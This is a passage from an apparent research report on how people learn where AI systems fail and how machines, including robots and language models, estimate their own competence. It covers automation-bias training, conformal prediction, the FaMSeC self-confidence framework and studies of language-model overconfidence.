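The lessons produced a statistically significant gain on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) and none on exam questions. The evidence that the written rules caused the gain is weaker. Another group practised on traffic-light examples with feedback but without the written rules, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.9, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

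For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues point to the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI, and to GPT-3.5's explanations, which often showed that it was unsure. The gap matters because a person gains by taking over a group of cases only if the AI fails on them more often than the person would. For a person who is right a proportion *a* of the time, the group's error ratio must be above (1 − *a*)/*a*. If people are equally accurate on every group, that threshold is 0.27 for traffic lights, so the AI has to fail on just over one case in five. For exam questions it is 0.89, so the AI has to fail on almost half. Groups that bad are rarer, and a person who is right 53% of the time gains little by taking them over.

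Learners must also be able to tell which group a case belongs to. According to the card for the traffic-light task, the AI was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four and 86% on images with none. To use those figures, a person must first know whether the image contains traffic lights.

### Why the lessons on exam questions failed

Stringham and colleagues looked for other explanations of this failure, such as GPT-3.5's errors having no teachable pattern. They did find teachable patterns when they grouped questions by their existing labels, such as the subject of an exam question. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU had an error ratio above 0.5, so a single guideline against using GPT-3.5 for such mathematics would have covered all its errors in those subjects. Two health subjects also passed the threshold and accounted for 37% of its errors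 on health questions.

The failure may have happened because the software described those patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues gave four methods a set of wrong answers without the labels, and had another language model grade how well the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 to 5. Across seven combinations of model and question set, the method from the 2023 lessons averaged about 2.9. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common averaged about 3.6. Descriptions graded 3 often left out something important, and those graded 2 could mislead. One description graded 2 warned especially about adding and subtracting fractions, although the problems were about multiplying and dividing them. The researchers did not test whether better descriptions would have made the teams more accurate.

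The third possible explanation was that the test could miss what people had learned. A learner may recognise a question that the model will get wrong and still not know the answer, so the team's accuracy does not improve. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating failures (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (d = 0.88).

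Accuracy rose on ten subjects, most of all on global facts (0.13 to 0.87), and fell on four, including moral scenarios (0.64 to 0.12) and machine learning (0.50 to 0.08). No description mentioned moral scenarios, but one listed sociology as a strength of GPT-3.5, and learners seem to have applied it to moral questions as well. Before the lesson, participants expected GPT-3.5 to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, compared with three afterwards. A vague description of a strength can therefore lead people to rely on a model where they had rightly doubted it.

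This is weak evidence that the lessons work. Participants saw the same questions twice and there was no untaught group, so some may have improved just by thinking about a question again. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, after a pilot with six online workers, only two of whom they trusted to have understood the task.

Another doubt is that much of the improvement may have come from knowing what the guidelines covered, which is easier than knowing where GPT-3.5 fails. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants got these right by recognising that no guideline applied. They could hardly do that before seeing the guidelines, and their accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 0.63. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone raised it by about 16 percentage points. The total gain was 20 points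 among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 among the rest.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Human factors researchers have tried a simpler method: letting trainees experience failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

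The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses before. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because everyone had seen it fail by then.

The effect was limited to the kind of failure the students had experienced. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch for missed alarms. This is what Lee and See call functional specificity. It is desirable, but it means that training has to include a failure of every function that matters.

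Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the same idea with 88 students and an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the last, wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also checked slightly more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%), and the difference lasted the full two hours.

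These results seem to conflict with a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without proper checking, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support that conclusion for instructions, since most of the students who had only been warned missed the first failure. Experiencing a failure reduced errors considerably but did not eliminate them. It can't help much when people check and still go wrong. In the second experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

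General warnings about AI may have similar limits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims from an AI.

A flawless demonstration may even do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No comparison group saw an early failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first ten suggestions contributed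 to these drops.

### What clinicians ask to be told

Clinicians want to know more than where a system fails. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about its strengths and limitations, its "point of view" and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they learn about a colleague who gives them second opinions, such as how strict that colleague's standards are. Coverage and error ratio leave this out because they don't distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm. A pathologist who knows that a system rarely misses cancer but often raises false alarms can rely more on its negative results than on its positive ones.

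A radiologist at a Swedish hospital, quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, wanted training to explain what the tool is supposed to do, in what context and why it exists. Lee and See's scheme classes this as information about purpose. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, says users should also know what use US regulators cleared a tool for, and that its failures can differ from a human's.

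*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends that trainees review cases where the AI disagreed with experts and write down why they would accept or reject its advice. Hospitals could collect such cases through a shadow deployment, in which the AI runs alongside normal work but nobody acts on its output. Many sources reviewed in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* recommend shadow deployment. It would also let trainees study errors the AI made on the hospital's own patients.

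### When a lesson goes out of date

A guideline describes one version of a model. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5 but only one for the later GPT-4o. At least four of the five guidelines for GPT-3.5 would therefore have been too cautious for GPT-4o, and people who kept following them would have underused it.

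Developers can rerun the software that finds failure patterns after every update, but users then have to learn the new guidelines. How long people remember such lessons is also unknown, because all these experiments tested learners within a few hours. The threshold may need to change as well. If a model is right 98% of the time overall and 90% of the time on its worst group, that group's error ratio is only 0.11. Teaching users about that group could still be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences, but they would find the model right nine times out of ten when they had been told to doubt it.

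### When the learner can't solve the case either

Stringham and colleagues leave open what people should do when they recognise that a model is likely to fail but can't do the task themselves. Someone who followed a guideline to avoid the model on a group with an error ratio of 0.5, for example, would probably get more questions wrong. The model is right 67% of the time on that group, while the average participant in the exam experiment was right 53% of the time without help.

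A guideline could instead tell people to check the answer against another source or ask a colleague. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) reports that combining several doctors' judgements led to more appropriate reliance on AI. When someone has to answer and no help is available, they may do best to use the model's answer and treat it as doubtful.

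Training can also make the problem less common by teaching people the task as well as the machine's limits. Before using the automated aid, the spacecraft trainees spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults without it. Reichenbach and colleagues also tested their students on these skills and admitted only those who passed. The benefits of seeing the aid fail may therefore depend on having learned to do the task without it.

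## How robots and classifiers estimate that a task is beyond them

Lessons about an AI's failures come from tests that developers run before anyone uses it. A machine can also produce a *self-assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is to succeed at its current task. This could warn a user about a particular image or journey without requiring them to memorise guidelines. However, the machine usually bases the estimate on the same data and assumptions it uses for the task, so a gap in them can cause errors in both.

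### Class probabilities

Most image classifiers already produce numbers that look like a self-assessment. The network computes a score for each class it was trained to recognise. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for "cyclist", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car" become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "cyclist" gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

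If only about 74% of such answers are right, developers can correct the probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which means dividing every score by a constant. They choose the constant by checking the resulting probabilities against results on labelled images not used in training. Dividing the three scores above by 2 lowers the probability of "cyclist" to 74% without changing which class comes first.

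The correction holds only for images like the ones the developers used to choose the constant. Softmax always divides 100% among the classes the network was trained to recognise, so a network trained on cyclists, pedestrians and cars must label a picture of a horse as some mixture of those three. Confidence also doesn't reliably fall as images get stranger. For example, suppose a simple classifier adds up weighted pixel values and gives one class a score of 2 and the other 0, which makes it 88% confident. If a camera fault triples every pixel value, the score of 2 becomes 6 and confidence rises to 99.8%, even though the classifier was never trained on such an image. Deep networks are more complicated, but they also often give high confidence to images unlike anything in their training data.

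### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch such images before anyone relies on the answer. The detector compares the new image with a record of the training data, usually stored as features, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an image. It measures how far the new image's features are from those of the training images, for example by averaging the distance to the nearest ten, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the distance is above a cutoff. Developers often set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% are wrongly flagged.

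A detector can only pick up differences that its features capture. If a network has learned to recognise lorries from any angle, a lorry lying on its side across the road may produce much the same features as one driving normally. The detector then raises no alarm, and the classifier reports high confidence. Developers can test a detector on unusual images they have thought of, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is hard to anticipate how novelty will arise in a system's operating conditions.

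A system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. A car in a new colour may be unlike any in the training data and still easy to recognise. GPT-3.5 often failed at school mathematics, a common subject, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have missed many of those errors.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier but needs labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.

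Suppose a developer has 99 such images and wants the set to contain the right class at least 90% of the time. For each image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct class, so a higher result means a worse prediction. The developer then sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. (For *n* images and a permitted error rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives an image 55% for cyclist, 35% for pedestrian and 10% for car, the set is {cyclist, pedestrian}. A system could pass every image with more than one class in its set to a person.

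The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

It follows from ranking all 100 images, the new one and the other 99, by how badly the network did on them. If the new image is equally likely to have any rank, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 on which the network did best, and in that case its correct class is in the set. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

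The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. It fails if the 99 images show roads in daylight and the new one shows a snowy night, because the new image is then more likely to rank near the top. If the network gives 97% to the wrong class, the set will contain only that class, and the output will look the same to the user as it does for the easiest cases. The developer could restore the guarantee for snowy nights by recalibrating on labelled examples of them, if any are available.

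Even within the competency envelope, the guarantee holds only on average. In this report's opening example, with 80 routine cases and 20 hard ones, the sets could contain the right answer in all 80 routine cases but only 10 of the hard ones and still reach 90%.

### Simulating the task first

A robot's task usually takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin it, so confidence in classifying a single image is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) describes a way to simulate the task instead. It uses a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict how the robot and its surroundings will change after each action. Given the robot's starting position and its *policy* (the rule by which it chooses actions), the software simulates the task many times and counts the outcomes.

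In one experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 rehearsals, the researchers could generate statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and estimates such as a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second. A user can therefore ask about whichever outcome matters to them.

Acharya and colleagues checked the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Over 1,000 starting positions, their world model scored 0.088 on the ball task, compared with 0.162 for a model that predicts only one future and 0.199 for one with no memory of earlier steps.

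The gap was wider on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, when random disturbances were added. The single-future model scored 0.485 and the paper's model scored 0.175. A model that predicts one future can only forecast 0 or 1, so each mistake adds 1 to the total. The single-future model was therefore wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

These world models receive one real observation, the starting position, and predict everything after that from their own earlier predictions. An error in the first second of a rehearsal can therefore affect the rest of it.

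### Five reasons for confidence

A single forecast doesn't show why a robot is likely to fail. The road may be dangerous, or the robot may have planned its route badly. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) separate such causes with a framework called *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence* (FaMSeC). Other researchers have written programs that check a robot's design assumptions one by one, but Israelsen and colleagues argue that a complex robot depends on too many assumptions for its designers to list.

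Their example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor who knows little about the software has to decide whether to send the truck or cancel the trip. The truck plans with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every result and the reward for it. An algorithm called a solver searches this model for a good policy. FaMSeC has five factors:

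- *Outcome assessment* rates how good the results are likely to be if the truck follows its policy.
- *Solver quality* rates whether the solver's shortcuts have produced a good enough policy.
- *Model and data validity* rates how well the model of the roads and the gang fits reality.
- *Alignment with user intent* rates whether the model and its rewards capture what the supervisor wants.
- *Historical performance and experience* draws on past trips, including those of other trucks.

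Only outcome assessment and solver quality have detailed implementations. For alignment with user intent, Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for checking whether a model includes everything that matters to the user.

### Outcome assessment

To compute outcome assessment, the software simulates the policy many times and records the total reward from each run. The user sets a threshold, the lowest reward that would be acceptable. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

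*U* = average amount by which the reward exceeds the threshold (0 for runs below it)

*L* = average amount by which the reward falls short of the threshold (0 for runs above it)

These are called the upper and lower partial moments. Their ratio, *U*/*L*, is 1 when gains and shortfalls balance, but it can be anything from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to read. Israelsen and colleagues therefore put its logarithm through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

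score = 2 / (1 + e^(−ln(*U*/*L*))) − 1

Since e^(−ln(*U*/*L*)) is just *L*/*U*, this simplifies to:

score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The full version multiplies the logarithm by a constant, *k*, that sets how steep the curve is. The simple form above uses *k* = 1.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, applied outcome assessment to a robot crossing a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for driving into a crater. Suppose that in 70 of 100 simulated runs it reaches the goal in ten moves, for a reward of +90, and in the other 30 it falls into a crater on the tenth move, for −110. With a threshold of 0:

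*U* = 0.7 × 90 = 63

*L* = 0.3 × 110 = 33

score = (63 − 33) / (63 + 33) = 30/96 = 0.3125

Conlon and colleagues translate scores into five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A score from 0.25 up to 0.75 is "good", and the operator would then read that the robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal.

The formula that Conlon and colleagues print, 2 / (1 + e^(*U*/*L*)) − 1, would not produce this score because it leaves out the minus sign and the logarithm. With *U* = 63 and *L* = 33, it gives −0.74, which is close to "very bad" for a robot that usually succeeds. Their definition of *L* also averages the rewards themselves rather than the shortfalls, which would make *L* equal to −33 and the score +0.74. At a threshold of 0, the printed formula could not produce the full range of labels with either sign of *L*, because the score is never positive if *L* is positive and never negative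 if *L* is negative. The software in their experiment may well have used the correct version.

Averaging raw rewards also causes a problem when the threshold changes. If the user demands at least 50 points, the correct moments become 0.7 × 40 = 28 and 0.3 × 160 = 48, and the score drops to −0.26. The raw averages stay at 63 and −33, so a stricter user would get the same assessment as a lenient one.

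### How to read the score

The score is not a probability, though it looks like one. *U* − *L* always equals the average reward minus the threshold, so a positive score means only that the robot's average reward is above the threshold. The table gives the scores for four robots, all with a threshold of 0.

| Simulated rewards | Chance of meeting the threshold | *U* | *L* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
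| +90 (70%), −110 (30%) | 70% | 63 | 33 | 0.31 |
| +9 (70%), −11 (30%) | 70% | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.31 |
| +900 (10%), −40 (90%) | 10% | 90 | 36 | 0.43 |
| +1 (100%) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot in the third row fails nine times out of ten but scores higher than the first row's robot because its rare successes are worth so much. The robot in the last row barely meets the threshold but does so every time, and gets the top score. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of outcomes can share a score, and suggest computing it for several thresholds or scoring each kind of outcome separately. Where only success or failure matters, they replace the two moments with the probabilities of success and failure, so the first robot would get (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.4, though "70%" would be clearer to many users.

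### Whether the plan is any good

A low outcome score can come from a hard task or a bad plan. In one simulation, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver before it had finished improving its policy, and outcome assessment fell to −1 on a map where a finished policy did much better. The score was correct for that policy, but the supervisor would have done best to give the solver more time rather than cancel the delivery.

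Solver quality is meant to reveal this by comparing the rewards from the truck's own solver with those from a *trusted solver*, which uses more computing power than the truck can carry. Running the trusted solver before every trip would defeat the purpose, so the researchers ran it beforehand on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict its results on new road networks. The comparison depends on how much the two sets of rewards overlap and on the size of the difference between their averages, relative to the rewards seen across many tasks. The result ranges from 0 (much worse than the trusted solver) through 1 (equally good) to 2 (much better).

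The published formula for this factor also contains errors. The 2025 version subtracts the truck's average reward from the trusted solver's, so a better solver would get a lower score. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues' earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), subtracts in the correct order. Both versions divide the resulting quantity by 5 before applying an S-shaped curve, and state that the score levels off when the quantity is about 1. Dividing gives a score of only 1.10 at that point, whereas multiplying by 5 would give 1.99.

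In simulations, the factor detected a limit that a supervisor who had watched the truck handle a small network could easily have missed. On a network with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as a trusted solver that looked nine ahead. On one with 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, those that looked seven or ten ahead did far worse. A solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large network, better than most that looked further. The researchers suspect that the others looked far enough ahead to detect danger but not far enough to find a way round it, and lost points while they waited.

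### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, which was meant to produce systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it in a form people can easily understand. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

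The passenger needs both numbers, because high accuracy over a few trials may be luck. If the second car got 98 out of 99 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 94.5%, which is still higher than the first car's. This estimate holds only if the 99 trials were typical of the night ahead. Conformal prediction relies on a form of the same assumption.

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a summary of its request for proposals, divides the work into four parts. Systems should remember the conditions they have encountered, summarise their own behaviour in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and combine the two into statements of their competence. The fourth part was a demonstration on military platforms. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts totalling $20.9 million for three years of research and a year of demonstrations.

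DARPA's *CAML* page describes the aims of the programme, which has ended, but gives no results; the published results come from the research teams. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, BAE's first software release could detect when a system was in an environment it had not trained for. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe a fuller version, which they tested on a network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car.

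The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and trained the network on half of them. Their software learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy, and grouped the network's internal activity into "strategies". If the network usually follows one strategy in the dark but switches to one it has used only in sunshine, the software can treat the answer as suspect, however confident the network is.

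CAML asked its teams to specify their own measures of success, and BAE's team reported on three of them:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Identifying the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Predicting the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Predicting how well the network will perform | 80% from a short summary of conditions, 99% from the full description |

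The fidelity figures matter most for a human partner because a person in a moving car can use only a short summary, and the prediction was weakest for short summaries. A fourth measure, reliability, is how often the system meets requirements its operator sets, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. Planer and Sierchio explain this measure but give no result for it. All their figures come from simulated roads in kinds of weather the designers chose, so the figures don't show how the software would perform in conditions nobody had anticipated.

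### Confident assessments from a wrong model

Simulation has the same weakness in a more serious form. Suppose the robot that scored 0.3125 is about to cross a grid covered in ice, which its world model does not include. It reaches the goal in 70% of its simulations but will reach it only 40% of the time on the ice. The true moments are 0.4 × 90 = 36 and 0.6 × 110 = 66, so the true score is −30/102, or about −0.29, and the operator will see "good" when the correct report is "bad".

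Running more simulations makes the robot's estimate of its chances more precise, but it doesn't correct for the ice that the simulations leave out. The standard error of the estimated 70% is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and about 0.5 with 10,000.

Israelsen and colleagues (2018) explain that outcome assessment, as first developed, assumed a perfect model of the task, a perfect reading of the user's wishes, the best possible policy and earlier experience of the same task. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) describe taking the same approach, studying outcome assessment and solver quality while holding the other factors at their ideal levels. Solver quality drops only the assumption about the policy. If the truck's solver and the trusted solver both use a map that doesn't show that a bridge is closed, their plans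 can match perfectly even though the truck can't follow the route. The framework also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, so a missed obstacle would not lower either score.

Acharya and colleagues' world model has a similar limit. They acknowledge that it captures only *aleatoric* uncertainty, the kind of randomness present in its training examples, and not *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. When they varied the strength of the arm between 50% and 100% without giving the model the value, its Brier score was 0.060, its best on any version of the ball task, but its training examples had covered that range.

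*Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023), a follow-up, adds uncertainty about the model itself by putting a probability distribution over the model's parameters. In effect, the software uses many versions of the world model that all fit the data. If some versions give the robot a 90% chance of success and others 40%, the data are insufficient to show which is right. The method gave well-calibrated forecasts on two simulated problems. It should help most where data are scarce, but if every version of the model leaves out ice, they may all give a 70% chance of success, with no disagreement to reveal the omission.

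FaMSeC's factor for catching such errors is model and data validity. Israelsen and colleagues propose testing whether the model could plausibly have produced the events the robot has recorded. If the model gives each turn a 90% chance of going as planned, four or fewer of a truck's first ten turns should go as planned only about once in 7,000 tries. If that happens, the model is almost certainly wrong, and the robot should treat its other scores as unreliable and assess the task again. But the truck can collect this evidence only by driving, so it has none when the supervisor has to decide whether to send it on its first trip on a new road network.

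## Whether language models can predict their own failures

The software in the doughnut truck has to simulate a journey many times to estimate its chance of success. A language model will give an estimate when asked, for any task a person can describe. If the estimates are lower for the jobs that go wrong, engineers could use them to decide which long programming jobs to delegate to a model and which results to check.

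### Where the estimate comes from

A language model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that it might write next. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 25%, a developer can read 70% as its confidence in "Canberra". This works for one-word answers and multiple-choice questions. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is divided among them, so a low figure may reflect only the choice of wording.

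A simpler method is to ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage. This *stated confidence* works for any task, but it may not match the model's internal probabilities. Another method is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of the ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computing, and a model with a consistent misconception will repeat it every time.

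For longer tasks, developers can have a separate *agent* inspect the work and estimate whether it is correct. An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as file search. If the reviewing agent is a copy of the model that did the work, it may miss the same errors.

### Calibration error and the ROC curve

Suppose a model forecasts its success on ten tasks. It gives six of them 90% and solves three, and gives the other four 60% and solves one. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between forecast and result in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

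ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.50| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.25| = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Here the ECE equals the model's *overconfidence*, which is its average forecast (78%) minus its success rate (40%), because the forecasts were too high in both groups.

The ROC curve measures discrimination. It plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted as a user varies the lowest forecast they will accept. In this example, a cutoff of 90% accepts three of the four successes (75%) and three of the six failures (50%). A cutoff of 60% accepts everything, and one above 90% accepts nothing. The area under the line joining these three points, called the AUROC, is 0.625. It equals the pairwise measure of discrimination from the opening example, so 0.5 means chance. Of the 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher forecast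 in 9 and ties in 12. Counting each tie as half gives (9 + 6)/24 = 0.625.

Subtracting 38 points from every forecast cuts the ECE from 0.38 to 0.024 but leaves the AUROC at 0.625, because the tasks stay in the same order.

Psychologists call discrimination *metacognitive sensitivity*. Researchers still disagree about how much of it language models have, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues.

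### Deciding which jobs to take

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above chance, meaning they tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

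They then offered each model nine paid programming jobs in a row. A model could decline a job or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result of each job it accepted before the next offer. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

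Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many jobs it accepted and kept earning roughly nothing. Even the models that improved forecast success more than half the time.

Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer jobs, since the models' AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model solves 60% of the jobs in the half it rates higher and 40% in the other half. Accepting every job earns nothing, but accepting only the higher-rated half earns 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10, or 10 cents per offer. The model could already partly tell the jobs apart, but its forecasts were too high for that to affect its choices. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models chose sensibly given their own forecasts,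 so better calibration alone would have improved their decisions.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new forecast after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work went on, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve. These models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first. Their confidence then gradually rose on the tasks they failed, and their AUROC dropped below its starting point. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the rest.

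### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate the chance that a fix written by another agent, running on the same model, would succeed. The fixes were for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Some of the estimating agents saw only the task and the existing code, others reviewed the finished fix, and a third group reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs. None of them could run the tests.

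| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast in ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC in ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE in ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE when looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

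Gemini's forecasts of its chance of success, made before it started the tasks, averaged 99%, which left almost no room to mark some tasks as harder than others. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%.

Someone who knew only each model's success rate on such tasks could have made better forecasts than any of the agents. Forecasting GPT's success rate of 35% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, where lower is better. The GPT agents' best method scored 0.31. The same approach gives 0.20 for Claude, whose best score was 0.26, and 0.17 for Gemini, whose best score was 0.51.

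For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts a reviewer from how hard the task is. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, an agent gave it a 45% chance of success because a correct fix depended on knowing the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing a tidy-looking fix, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but the fix failed.

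The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. All three differences are in the same direction, but three independent comparisons would agree in direction a quarter of the time even if timing made no difference. These three also aren't fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks.

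On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's fixes as well as their own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own.

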